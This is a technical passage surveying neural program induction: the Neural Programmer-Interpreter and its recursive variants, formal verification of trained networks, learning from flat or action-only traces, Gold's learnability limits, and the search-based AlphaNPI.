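Given the array [9, 2, 5], BSTEP first swaps 9 and 2 and moves the pointers. It then calls itself, swaps 9 and 5, and stops at the end of the array, leaving [2, 5, 9].

The core now runs only combinators. At each step it chooses one of the three blanks or the combinator itself, so it has four options no matter how large the library becomes. A separate table records which program fills each blank. The embedding of a one-line program consists of the keys of its parts joined end to end, and a fixed parser reads it without involving the core.

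Xiao and colleagues prove that if the core runs the combinators correctly and the detectors work, the system can run any program built from them on inputs of any length. Adding a program cannot disturb the existing ones. They also argue, without a formal proof, that any recursive program can be rewritten in this form, and they give a procedure for doing so. A frozen core can therefore run a very wide range of programs, but only because ordinary symbolic machinery does much of the interpreting. A new program's embedding simply encodes a line of code.

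The core has very little left to learn. Eleven short traces cover the four combinators. To test the core's capacity, Xiao and colleagues listed all 57 combinators that fit certain restrictions, such as branching only at the start, and an LSTM with five cells learned every one.

They also tested whether networks with a frozen core forget old programs. Both kinds of network learned a first set perfectly before training on a second. The network with combinators then reached 97.7% on the new set and still got 100% on the old one. A comparable NPI exceeded 90% on the new programs, but its accuracy on the old ones fell to between 1.7% and 12.9%. Nothing was lost in the MAX experiment, but Xiao and colleagues don't mention using either of Reed and de Freitas's safeguards for the comparison network, and many of its old and new programs had the same structure. The result shows that freezing the core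 does not by itself prevent forgetting, but it may overstate how much an NPI with safeguards would forget.

The small number of choices also made training with rewards possible. With a gradual curriculum and more practice on the combinators it was getting wrong, the network learned the first three combinators in 91 of 100 runs, while the comparable NPI never did. In a later stage, the network had to fill in the missing step of a program that finds the largest number. It succeeded in 79 of 100 runs, sometimes with a step from bubble sort and sometimes with one from selection sort. It then learned to assemble the complete sorting program in 62 of 100 runs. The network found part of a composition that it had not been shown, although Xiao and colleagues had chosen the subtasks and supplied most of the surrounding program.

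Papazov and colleagues removed the need for a new embedding by writing the program on the grid, next to its input. They trained a controller with 4,335 weights on 75 traces of a hand-designed interpreter running five programs. With its weights fixed, the controller also ran five programs not in the training data. It handled inputs of up to 500 symbols, although the training inputs had at most five. They then extracted a discrete version from the trained network and proved that it can simulate any Turing machine.

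### Neural Task Programming

An NPI can handle longer inputs, but it still needs training for each new program. That is a serious limitation for a robot, which may have to put the same objects in different places every day. *Neural Task Programming* (Xu, Nair and colleagues, 2017) extended the NPI so that a single demonstration of a new task is enough. The demonstration is a video or a recording of where the objects moved, and the system takes it as input, much as a program takes an argument.

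Each program passes on only the part of the demonstration that its sub-program needs. If the task is to build several towers of blocks, the top-level program selects the part where the first block is moved and passes it to a program called pick_and_place. That program passes the part showing the pick-up to another program. This continues down to ready-made robot functions that move the arm and open or close the gripper. To select a part, a network estimates how likely each moment of the demonstration is to be the start or the end of that part.

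Xu and colleagues also removed the hidden state, so the core's decision depends only on the current program, its part of the demonstration and the present situation. They still trained it on full traces generated by a hand-written expert program.

In the first task, the robot had to sort four kinds of objects into four containers. There are 256 ways to assign kinds to containers, and the training data covered only four of them, chosen so that every kind went into every container once. On the other 252, the system succeeded more than 90% of the time with 4 to 40 objects. A network without sub-programs succeeded about 40% of the time with few objects and about 25% with many.

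The second task was to stack eight blocks into a given arrangement. After training on 1,000 arrangements, the system did almost as well on new ones as on those it had seen. Xu and colleagues then simulated an opponent that had a 25% chance of pushing the towers after each block:

| Core | Success without pushes | Success with pushes |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden state | 86.3% | 66.3% |
| With hidden state | 88.4% | 42.2% |

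The hidden state helped slightly when nothing went wrong. But when a tower fell, the core with a hidden state was much less likely to recover, probably because its record of past steps no longer matched the blocks on the table.

On a real robot, the system completed 18 of 20 stacking tasks and 8 of 10 sorting tasks. Three of the four failures were physical, such as a bad grasp, and the fourth was a wrong decision by the program. The system was less accurate when it worked from video, and training that version took ten days on eight graphics processors.

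Several of the same researchers later dropped the hierarchical traces. The system in *Neural Task Graphs* (Huang, Nair and colleagues, 2018) learns from plain lists of actions. It turns the demonstration into a graph of which action can follow which, then uses the current image to choose among the possible next actions. The researchers report success rates over 25% higher than those of Neural Task Programming, with training data that was much less detailed.

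## Recursion and proofs of correctness for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter

Neural Task Programming made a robot more reliable by removing the core's hidden state, which could hold an outdated record of past steps. Cai and colleagues had earlier kept the hidden state but limited how much of the past it could hold. They changed only the NPI's training traces, not its architecture, so that programs call themselves instead of repeating their steps in a loop. The hidden state resets to zero at every call, so it carries nothing over from earlier repetitions. The resulting programs solved every valid test input, and Cai and colleagues proved that those for addition, quicksort, topological sort and a variant of bubble sort will solve any valid input.

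A recursive program calls itself. It needs base cases, which it can finish without calling itself, and reduction rules, which turn every other case into a smaller one. When the task is adding two numbers, the base case is a column with no digits, and the reduction rule is to add the rightmost column and then treat everything to its left as a new, shorter sum.

### The same sum with and without recursion

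The table shows how the main program, ADD, adds 96 and 125 under each kind of trace. It omits the details of the sub-programs ADD1 and LSHIFT, which are the same in both traces.

| What happens | Looping trace | Recursive trace |
|---|---|---|
| ADD1 adds the ones | ADD, step 1 | first ADD, step 1 |
| LSHIFT moves the pointers left | ADD, step 2 | first ADD, step 2 |
| ADD calls itself | – | first ADD, step 3 |
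| ADD1 adds the tens | ADD, step 3 | second ADD, step 1 |
| LSHIFT moves the pointers left | ADD, step 4 | second ADD, step 2 |
| ADD calls itself | – | second ADD, step 3 |
| ADD1 adds the hundreds | ADD, step 5 | third ADD, step 1 |
| LSHIFT moves the pointers left | ADD, step 6 | third ADD, step 2 |
| ADD calls itself | – | third ADD, step 3 |

The fourth ADD finds no digits and stops. Both versions write the same digits and move the same pointers in the same order, but the looping version updates ADD's hidden state many more times. By the 3,000th digit it has made almost 6,000 updates, while training on three-digit numbers never took it past about six, and nothing guarantees that the network still behaves correctly that far beyond its training. In the recursive version, ADD never gets beyond step 3, so it cannot record how many columns it has already added, and it handles the 3,000th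 column exactly as it handles the third.

ADD calls itself only as its last step, which programmers call tail recursion. The outer ADD has nothing left to do after the inner one returns, so the system can discard the outer call's saved state as soon as the inner call starts. Otherwise a 5,000-digit sum would leave 5,000 unfinished calls on the stack. ADD1, LSHIFT and CARRY needed no changes because they never run for more than four steps.

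### Three loops in bubble sort

Bubble sort has three loops. BUBBLE sweeps through the array by calling BSTEP once for each pair of neighbours, RESET brings the pointers back by calling LSHIFT once for each place, and the main program, BUBBLESORT, alternates between the two until it has made enough sweeps. Cai and colleagues tried a partly recursive version, in which only BUBBLESORT calls itself, and a fully recursive one, in which BSTEP and LSHIFT also call themselves. They trained each version on 100 traces of arrays with at most two numbers and tested it on 30 random arrays of each length in the table.

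| Version | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Lengths 8, 20 and 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% |
| Partly recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Fully recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Partial recursion hardly helped. Of 30 arrays of length 3, the partially recursive version sorted seven and the looping version sorted two. At length 4, each sorted three. The hidden state now resets before every sweep, but within a sweep it still carries over from one pair of neighbours to the next. Even one such loop is enough to keep the network from sorting longer arrays reliably, because it can still learn to stop after a fixed number of comparisons.

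Reed and de Freitas's looping program sorted much longer arrays, but they had trained it on arrays of up to 20 numbers, so these figures do not contradict theirs. A second experiment by Cai and colleagues is a fairer test of looping. They trained a variant of bubble sort on just three traces, two from arrays of seven numbers and one from an array of six. The looping version sorted every test array of up to five numbers, 90% of those with six and 86.7% of those with seven, but only 6.7% of those with eight and none with nine. The point of failure therefore moved with the length of the training arrays, as one would expect if the network had learned something about length. The recursive version sorted every test array, including the longest, which had 70 numbers.

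### Quicksort and topological sort

Quicksort uses a more complex kind of recursion. It takes the last number in the array as a pivot, moves every number no larger than the pivot to the front, and puts the pivot directly after them. With [4, 1, 3], the pivot is 3. The 1 moves to the front and the 3 goes next to it, giving [1, 3, 4]. The program then calls itself twice, first to sort the part before the pivot and then to sort the part after it, so when the first call returns, it has to resume where it left off. A looping version instead keeps a list of the parts it still has to sort.

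Cai and colleagues trained both versions on four traces of arrays with five numbers:

| Array length | Looping | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| 15 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 100% |
| 25 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 100% |

The looping version did generalize a little beyond its training length, then declined gradually.

The fourth task, topological sort, orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge leads from an earlier node to a later one. This is possible only if no path leads back to its starting point. The program explores the graph along its edges and colours each node white, grey or black to show whether it is untouched, in progress or finished. Trained on a single trace, from a graph with five nodes and five edges, the recursive version solved every test graph of up to 70 nodes. The looping version solved only 6.7% of other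 graphs with five nodes and none with eight or more. Cai and colleagues note that the two versions' traces contain the same sequence of basic operations. The graph and the network were also the same, so the difference must come from how the trace divides those operations into calls.

With six training traces instead of one, however, the looping version solved every test graph, up to 120 nodes. The looping adder failed only when Cai and colleagues cut its training set from 200 traces to five single-digit sums. The recursive adder could then still solve long sums made up of those pieces, such as 822 + 233 after seeing 8 + 2 and 2 + 3. These results support the claim that recursion makes generalization more reliable when there are few examples, but not the authors' stronger claim that it is essential. Given more examples, a looping program can sometimes do equally well, though without any guarantee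 for untested lengths.

### Why a finite test can cover every input

The proof compares the trained network with a reference program P, the hand-written procedure that generated the traces. At each step, the network maps a step input (the encoder's observation, the current program and its arguments) to a step output (the next program, its arguments and the decision whether to stop).

Let V be the set of all sequences of step inputs that can occur within a single call when P runs on any valid input. If M is the trained network, the statement to prove is

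M(i) = P(i) for every sequence i in V

where both sides are the next step output. If V is finite, a computer can check this by running the network on every sequence.

The guarantee for all inputs follows by induction:

1. At the start, the network and P face the same environment.
2. Suppose they have made the same choices so far. Then the scratch pad, the pointers and the call stack are also the same, so the step inputs since the current call began form a sequence in V.
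3. The hidden state was zero when that call began, so this sequence alone determines the network's output. The check has already shown that the output matches P's.
4. The next choice is therefore the same as well, and there can never be a first step at which the two part ways.

The same reasoning would apply to a looping program, but its V is infinite because each longer sum gives ADD a longer sequence of step inputs. Nobody can predict what an LSTM will do after 10,000 updates without running all of them. Recursion limits the length of the sequences, and since the number of possible observations is also limited, there are only finitely many possible sequences.

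### The 20,181 sums

In recursive addition, one call to ADD deals with two neighbouring columns. It adds the right one and then moves the pointers to the left one. LSHIFT moves the four pointers one after another, so for a few steps the network sees a mixture of the two, but it never sees a third column. It is therefore enough to test every possible pair of neighbouring columns. Cai and colleagues assume that both numbers have the same number of digits and that neither begins with a zero unless it is a single digit. The cases can then be counted as follows:

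- **The left column contains digits.** The right column has 100 possible pairs of digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possibilities. The left column has 100 pairs of digits, and its carry follows from the right column. That gives 200 × 100 = 20,000 cases.
- **The left column is empty.** The right column then holds the leading digits. If neither is zero, there are 81 pairs and two possible carries, or 162 cases. The other 19 pairs contain a zero, so they can occur only in single-digit sums, where no carry comes in. That gives 181 cases.

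The total, 20,181, is the number of sums in Cai and colleagues' verification set, the complete problems that together produce every sequence in V. If a case needs an incoming carry, 1 + 9 in the column to the right can supply it.

This test covers the long carries that random tests miss and that most of the Neural GPUs got wrong. For the recursive adder, a carry across a thousand columns repeats one kind of local case a thousand times, in which two digits add up to 9 and a carry comes in. If the network handles every version of that case correctly once, it will handle it correctly in every column.

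The 200 training traces had at most three columns each, so they can have included no more than 600 of the 20,181 verification cases, or about 3%. The network had to generalize to the rest, and it passed every case. Training doesn't guarantee this result, so the proof depends on checking the trained network, and a network that failed the check would have no proof.

### Building a verification set

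Cai and colleagues worked out the cases for addition by hand, but the other tasks needed a more general procedure. For every sub-program, they recorded which observations can hold when it starts and which can hold when it ends. They began with everything the main program might observe on a valid input and followed P from there. At a basic action, they reasoned about how it could change the observation. At a call to a sub-program, they used their record for it so far. They repeated this until the records were complete, then obtained V from them.

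If V is too small, a real input may lead the network into a sequence that nobody checked. If V is too large, it includes sequences that can't occur or for which P has no defined answer. Once they had V, Cai and colleagues generated random arrays or graphs until these covered all of V.

| Task | Training traces | Verification set |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 sums of up to 3 digits | 20,181 sums |
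| Bubble sort, variant | 3 arrays of 6 or 7 numbers | 1 array of 10 numbers |
| Topological sort | 6 graphs of 5 or 7 nodes | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 arrays of 5 numbers | 1 array of 10 numbers |

On all four tasks, the trained network produced the same traces as P on the whole verification set. Cai and colleagues describe this as the first time anyone had verified a neural program. Kurach and colleagues had already confirmed by inspection that two of their rounded circuits work on inputs of any length, but those circuits were simple enough to read. The recursive NPI contains an LSTM that nobody can read, and the verification method treats it as a black box.

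Building the verification set V by hand requires close knowledge of the reference program, and a mistake in V would undermine the proof. Cai and colleagues suggested automating this step. A follow-up, *Learning what to learn in a neural program*, builds V by querying an oracle, a reference procedure that supplies the correct steps.

### How much the encoder gives away

It may seem surprising that one array of ten numbers can prove anything about sorting. The reason is that the quicksort network never sees the numbers. Its encoder compares them and passes on four yes-or-no answers:

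- whether the number now under consideration is no larger than the pivot
- whether the sweep has reached the pivot
- whether the next part of the array has more than one number left to sort
- whether the list of waiting parts is empty

The network only has to choose the right action for each sequence of these answers, and sorting ten numbers is enough to produce every possible sequence. In topological sort, the network's input likewise includes two colours and whether a stack is empty, but no node numbers. Cai and colleagues hid the node numbers because larger graphs would contain ones that never appeared in training.

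For bubble sort, the encoder originally gave the network the two digits. Cai and colleagues found that this enlarged V unnecessarily and made a verification set much harder to construct, so they built a variant whose encoder indicates which number is larger. The proof applies only to this variant, not to the fully recursive program that scored 100% on arrays of 90 digits. They point out that the variant can sort anything that can be compared, while the original was limited to single digits. However, the network no longer has to learn what makes one number larger than another.

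They also rewrote quicksort to make it easier to verify. An earlier version lacked a basic action for moving one pointer to another's position, so it needed more sub-programs and more observations. It generalized just as well in practice, but the extra complexity made the base cases and reduction rules harder to work out. A designer who wants a proof therefore has to design the task to make one feasible, which is easy for a textbook algorithm but may not be for a procedure that nobody has analysed.

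### Images, speech and new tasks

The method needs a finite and preferably small set of possible observations. If the numbers in a sum were handwritten, each digit could be written in almost endless ways, and no verification set could include them all. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave images and speech to future work. They argue that recursion still helps because it reduces the problem to handling one small case correctly. It does, but that doesn't prove the network will be correct on long inputs. If a network read each handwritten digit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would read all 200 digits of two 100-digit numbers correctly only 13% of the time, even if its procedure for adding them were perfect.

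The combinator design of Xiao and colleagues separates perception from procedure, which at least shows where the uncertainty lies. Its detectors turn each observation into a yes or no before the core receives it, so a programmer can verify the core without knowing anything about the detectors. Xiao and colleagues count 2,078 test inputs to verify the six sub-programs of recursive bubble sort, and 123 to verify the four detectors in their own design. The count of 2,078 is far above the single array that Cai and colleagues used, probably because it refers to the version in which the network receives digits.

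Xiao and colleagues also point out that a proof holds only for the exact weights checked. If learning a second task changes the core's weights, the first task has no guarantee until it is verified again. Their own core needs checking only once, because adding new programs doesn't change its weights.

### Recursion supplied by the teacher

All of the recursion came from the training traces. Cai and colleagues wrote every ADD trace so that ADD calls itself after each column. When they included only one of the three necessary self-calls in the bubble sort traces, the network did not come up with the other two. They acknowledge this limitation and name it as the next problem, hoping for systems that can learn from partial or non-recursive traces and eventually find recursive structure themselves. The paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. But Song's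 later talk, *Deep Learning for Program Synthesis*, still lists the need for execution traces and the limited complexity of the learned algorithms as drawbacks of NPI-like approaches.

The reward-trained system of Pierrot and colleagues removed the first of these drawbacks. According to a referee's report published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), it extends the search over possible actions to recursive calls and learns to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and to sort. A designer still has to supply the sub-programs.

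A network trained without traces or a list of sub-programs may learn a method that isn't recursive. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* describes Transformers trained only on the inputs and outputs of recursive functions. They learned shortcuts that reproduce a function's outputs on many inputs without following its recursive definition. For one function, the researchers reconstructed the shortcut well enough to predict 91% of the network's failures.

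## Learning procedures from weaker supervision

Cai and colleagues had to write the recursion into every training trace, so someone had to know the algorithm and how to divide it into sub-programs. Input-output examples are much easier to produce, but a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold limits what any learner can learn from them.

### What Gold's theorem rules out

Gold considered a learner that receives an endless list of input-output examples of a computable function and guesses a program after each one. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold called this identification in the limit. Papazov and colleagues report that Gold proved no algorithm can succeed for every computable function, even if it chooses the inputs itself.

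The reason is that an opponent who knows the learner can construct a function that defeats it. The opponent starts with a few examples and searches for a way to continue them that makes the learner change its guess. There are two possible outcomes:

- The search always succeeds. Repeating it forever then defines a computable function on which the learner never settles.
- At some point, no continuation changes the guess. Many different functions fit the examples so far, and the learner will give the same answer for all of them, so it is right about at most one.

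The theorem is about learners that must work for all computable functions. It doesn't stop a learner from identifying addition, and Papazov and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic. It also doesn't apply if the learner can list all the candidate programs and knows that each one halts, as with programs that finish within n² steps on an input of length n. The learner can guess the first program on the list that fits the examples so far. Every wrong program ahead of the right one eventually fails on some example, so the learner reaches a correct program and keeps it. Copying, adding and sorting all belong to such classes, so Gold's theorem doesn't explain why, for example, most Neural GPUs failed on long carries.

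A trace shows the learner how many steps a computation took, which input-output examples don't. No general method can tell whether a candidate program that hasn't produced an answer yet will ever produce one. With a trace, the learner can run the candidate for the recorded number of steps and compare every action, which removes Gold's obstacle. In 2025, Papazov and Flammarion proved that records of an expert's actions are enough to identify any computable function in the limit. But their method tries all possible controllers in turn, which takes time exponential in the size of the expert. They also proved that no algorithm can learn every such expert from a number of traces that grows only polynomially with the expert's size.

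### Inferring the calls from flat traces

The traces that Reed and de Freitas used record every call and return. A flat trace records only the actions on the environment, such as moving a pointer or writing a digit. Flat traces are much easier to collect, because a program can log someone's mouse clicks but not the plan behind them. In *Neural Program Lattices*, Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017) trained an NPI mostly on flat traces.

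The difficulty is that many different call structures produce the same flat trace. If the trace is "write 3, move left, move left", one program may have performed all three actions, or it may have called a second program for the two moves. At every step, the network can act, call a sub-program or return, so the probability of a flat trace is a sum over all the full traces that could lie behind it:

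log P(flat trace) = log Σ P(full trace)

The number of full traces grows exponentially with their length, so Li and colleagues approximate the sum. At each time step t, they group together all executions that have the same call depth l and have performed the same number of recorded actions i. If y(t, l, i) is the total probability of a group, then

y(t+1, l, i) = p(return)·y(t, l+1, i) + p(act)·p(action i)·y(t, l, i−1) + p(call)·y(t, l−1, i)

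where each p is the network's probability in the group that the execution comes from. An execution counts only if it performs every recorded action and then returns from the main program. The method borrows from speech recognition, where a similar calculation matches a sound recording to a sequence of words without knowing when each word begins.

Executions in the same group may be running different programs, with different hidden states. The network keeps only a weighted average of these, much like the soft stack of Joulin and Mikolov. Grouping by the number of recorded actions still keeps the contents of the scratch pad exact, because that number determines them, and grouping by call depth ensures that every call has a matching return.

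For addition, Li and colleagues trained the network on 10 full traces and 150 flat ones, with one full trace and 15 flat ones for each length from 1 to 10 digits. On numbers of up to 1,000 digits, it did about as well as an NPI trained on 160 full traces. An NPI trained on only the 10 full traces did not generalize beyond ten digits, so the network evidently learned from the flat traces most of what it could not learn from the full ones. Both kinds of network were sensitive to the random seed, and Li and colleagues averaged over many seeds. The second task was to construct a rectangular building in a grid world where some blocks were already in place. The network again did much better than an NPI when only some of the traces were full.

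The network still needs a few full traces because a flat trace doesn't show which of the many ways to divide it into sub-programs is useful. An untrained network also assigns almost no probability to a long recorded sequence, so flat traces alone provide little signal at first.

Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures, which Roy Fox and colleagues introduced in 2018, follow the same approach with a simpler controller. Each procedure has a program counter, which together with the current observation determines whether to act, call another procedure or return. According to Pierrot and colleagues, the method needs "a few full execution traces" alongside the flat ones. They also cite Fox and colleagues' finding that adding flat traces helped only when the full traces were already enough for decent performance, which limits both methods.

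### Learning from actions alone

Papazov and colleagues train their controller only on partial traces. The controller works on an unbounded two-dimensional grid of symbols. At each step, it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell or stops. The traces come from an expert, a hand-designed machine with finitely many internal states. They list what the expert read and wrote and how it moved, but not its state. Papazov and colleagues compare this to watching a teacher at a blackboard, where students see the writing but not the teacher's thoughts.

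The controller's hidden state is a vector h, and each symbol x has three matrices of trained weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. When the controller reads x(t), it computes

- the new hidden state: h(t) = A[x(t)]·h(t−1)
- a score for every symbol it could write: s(t) = B[x(t)]·h(t−1)
- a score for every move: m(t) = C[x(t)]·h(t−1)

It then writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. The update has no gates and no tanh.

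Such a controller can imitate any machine with finitely many states. For example, to track whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s, it can use h = (1, 0) for even and h = (0, 1) for odd. The matrix A[1] swaps the two entries, and A[0] leaves them unchanged. A machine with d states needs a vector of d numbers, with a single 1 marking the current state. At the start of training, every A leaves the state unchanged and every score is zero. Gradient descent then reduces the squared difference between the scores and the expert's choices. Because the state update is only a product of matrices, the training program can multiply them in any grouping and process long traces in parallel.

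The controller trains on short sums and products. The table shows how far nine runs on each task generalized, with each run using a different training length or learning-rate schedule.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
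| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a controller had to match every one of the expert's actions on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. Structured numbers like these had exposed faults in the Neural GPU. Here, all nine runs on binary addition passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits.

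The controller has to take many more steps without a mistake than there are digits to add. The expert adds by taking one digit at a time from the second number, moving it across the grid to the first number, and adding it there. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers consisting entirely of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and one wrong move would have counted as a failure.

The controller's special form doesn't seem to be essential. Papazov and colleagues also trained an ordinary recurrent network and a GRU on the binary tasks, and selected runs of both passed the same tests. The combination of exact actions on an external grid and traces of those actions probably matters more. The reward-trained tape controllers of Zaremba and Sutskever had a similar grid-like memory but learned only from whether their output was correct, and they could not learn to add long numbers.

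The designer still has to know the algorithm to build the expert. In most runs, the length of the hidden vector also equalled the expert's number of states, though this isn't strictly necessary. The expert for binary addition has 11 states, and controllers with hidden vectors of length 8, 11, 14 and 17 all passed at 5,000 digits, while one with length 5 did not.

### A controller that runs other programs

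In the most ambitious experiment, the expert is an interpreter that runs a Turing machine described by a table on the grid, with the machine's input below the table. The expert has 15 states and can place three bookmarks on the grid, so it can jump between the table and the simulated tape without moving through the cells in between.

From 75 traces of this interpreter, the controller with 4,335 weights learned to run both the five programs in its training data and five new ones. The new programs flip every bit, compute the parity of each prefix, delete some of the bits, reverse a string, and copy a string. The controller passed the test on all ten programs with inputs of 500 symbols, a hundred times as long as any in training. For two of the training programs, the test also raised a setting from 5 to 500, so the controller had to read much larger tables.

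The controller learned one procedure, how to follow a table, and a new program only changes the table. The controller therefore does not need a new skill for each program, as the Neural Programmer-Interpreter did for MAX. But copying a 500-symbol string this way took up to 15,316,822 steps, and the controller had to get every step right in a situation that its training programs had not produced.

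In all these tests, including arithmetic, the program fed the controller the symbols that the expert had read and checked whether the controller's next action matched the expert's. The controller's own actions never affected what it read next. In principle this makes no difference to a perfect score, because a controller that matched every action would change the grid in the same way when running on its own, and so would read the same symbols and act the same. Only rounding could cause a difference, since most of the tests computed many steps in parallel, and the same matrix product can round differently when a computer calculates it one step at a time.

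### Wrong controllers that fit every short trace

The training traces don't determine the right procedure. To show this, Papazov and colleagues built a controller for binary addition that copies the expert, except that it counts the digits of the first number and stops when it reaches a fourth. On 1111 + 1, the expert reads the fourth 1, writes it back and moves right, while the wrong controller writes it back and halts with the sum unsolved.

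This controller produces the same trace as the expert on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits, so even a training set containing all of these pairs could not rule it out. It has only 14 states, three more than the expert. A similar controller for multiplication has 38 states instead of 32 and stops at a sixth digit.

Gradient descent usually didn't produce these solutions, even when the network had room for them. Papazov and colleagues trained versions with two or three times as many numbers in the hidden vector as the expert has states, and five of six runs on each task passed the full tests. The training method seems to favour rules that don't depend on length, but nobody has yet explained why, or how reliably it does so.

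A longer test would catch both of the wrong controllers, but no general method can say how long a test needs to be. Suppose an algorithm could take any two controllers and compute a length L, such that if they agree on all inputs up to L, they agree on every input. Now take any program N with some fixed input, and build two controllers that do the following on a grid input of length n:

1. Both simulate N for n steps, with identical visible actions.
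2. If N has halted by then, they finish with different actions.
3. If it has not, they finish with the same action.

The two controllers agree on every input exactly when N never halts. Anyone who could compute L could find out whether N halts by running both controllers on the finitely many inputs up to length L. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can compute L for every pair of controllers.

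For any particular pair of controllers, a sufficient length does exist. If the two differ, it is the length of the shortest input on which they differ. But finding this length requires some knowledge of how the controllers work, which Cai and colleagues used to construct their verification sets.

### Proofs about an extracted machine

A trained controller is technically already a machine with finitely many states, since a computer stores its numbers with finite precision. But eleven 32-bit numbers can take about 2³⁵² combinations of values, far too many to analyse. Papazov and colleagues therefore extract a small machine from the network:

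1. Run the trained controller on sample inputs and record its hidden vectors, the symbols it reads and its actions.
2. Link any two vectors that are closer than a distance ε, and treat each connected cluster as one state.
3. If one state and symbol lead to several clusters, merge those clusters.
4. If one state and symbol lead to different actions, halve ε and start again.

For binary addition, this produced a machine with 22 states, twice as many as the expert has. For decimal multiplication, it produced one with 182 states, compared with the expert's 108. The extra states can be different versions of the same stage in the procedure.

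The other method changes the network so that its matrices contain probabilities. Each column of A[x] corresponds to a current state and gives the probability of every possible next state. Extra training with a penalty of 1 − Σp² on each column pushes almost all the probability onto one entry, and picking the largest entry in each column gives the small machine directly. This version is easier to interpret but harder to train. It worked for binary arithmetic and the interpreter, but could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

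Papazov and colleagues prove that an extracted machine is correct by dividing the expert's procedure into phases, such as "walk left with a 1" or "pass on a carry". They match each phase with one state of the expert and one or more states of the extracted machine. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, they check that both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and arrive in matching states. Binary addition takes 50 checks, decimal multiplication 1,509 and the interpreter 160.

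The checks extend to all inputs by the same kind of induction Cai and colleagues used, because two machines that match before a step also match after it. A separate argument shows that the phases cover everything that can happen on a valid input. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. A program confirms the finite checks.

The eight proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication and the interpreter. The extracted interpreters correctly run every Turing machine that uses the symbols 0, 1 and blank, on every nonempty binary input. One of them fails on some empty inputs because the sample runs included no case where the first symbol is blank.

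### Carrying the proofs back to the network

These proofs are about the extracted machines. Applying them to the trained networks requires an assumption, which depends on the method of extraction.

Clustering relies on the assumption that no further run of the network, on any valid input, would change the extracted machine. The evidence is that the machine stopped changing as more runs were added. The last change came at run 23 of 100 for the interpreter, but at run 1,870 of 2,000 for decimal multiplication, which is much less reassuring. Neither result rules out a change on a longer input, where rounding errors have more time to build up.

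With probabilities, the assumption is that the hidden vector always stays close to the vector that has a single 1 for the correct state. Let ε be the largest total deviation from that vector at any step on any valid input, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a score. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over its nearest rival when the hidden vector is exact. The network then always acts like the extracted machine if

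μ > ε + 2ρ

The rounding error counts twice because it can lower the right action's score and raise its rival's. If the right action always scores at least 0.9 and every rival at most 0.1, then μ is at least 0.8, and the hidden vector can be quite inaccurate without causing a mistake. But ε has to hold for computations of any length, and measurements on finitely many runs can't establish that.

The proofs by Cai and colleagues need no such assumption. Their network's hidden state resets to zero at every call, so a finite test of the network itself covers everything it can do. But their method needs full traces that contain every recursive call. Papazov and colleagues need only the actions. However, their network carries its hidden state through millions of steps, and its guarantee depends on that state staying accurate.

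### Tests instead of demonstrations

Pierrot and colleagues trained their system, AlphaNPI, without any demonstrations. It combines the Neural Programmer-Interpreter with the method behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Each sub-program comes with a test. The sub-program that resets the two pointers, for example, succeeds if both are at the start of the list when it finishes. A run earns a reward of 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it doesn't.

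A network with random weights would almost never sort a list by accident, so AlphaNPI looks ahead before it acts. The network estimates a probability P for each possible next action and the chance V of eventual success. The search then simulates many sequences of actions. At each point, it tries the action with the highest value of Q + U + L. Q is the estimated reward from the simulations so far, L favours sub-programs just below the current one in the hierarchy, and

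U = c·P·√(visits to all actions) / (1 + visits to this action)

U is large for actions that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of U. After the simulations, the system chooses an action according to how often the search visited each one. The network then trains to predict those visit counts and the final reward, which improves the next search.

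When the search selects a sub-program that the network has already learned, the system runs that sub-program in a new search nested inside the current one, with the hidden state starting at zero. If the sub-program fails its test, the system discards the whole run, because otherwise the calling program could lose its reward for the sub-program's mistake. Training starts with the sub-programs at the bottom of the hierarchy and moves up a level once these work reliably.

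Pierrot and colleagues trained one version on looping bubble sort with lists of 2 to 7 numbers, and another on recursive bubble sort with lists of 2 to 4. They tested each on 40 random lists of each length in the table, with and without the search.

| Version | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 60 numbers | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping, with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Looping, network only | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
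| Recursive, with search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recursive, network only | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

With search, the recursive version matched the results of networks trained on full traces. Without search, both versions did badly on long lists. The network had therefore not learned an exact procedure, and the search was correcting its mistakes. Recursion alone didn't prevent the failures on long lists. A recursive network meets the same kinds of small problem on long and short lists, but if it gets one kind wrong, a longer list gives it more chances to fail.

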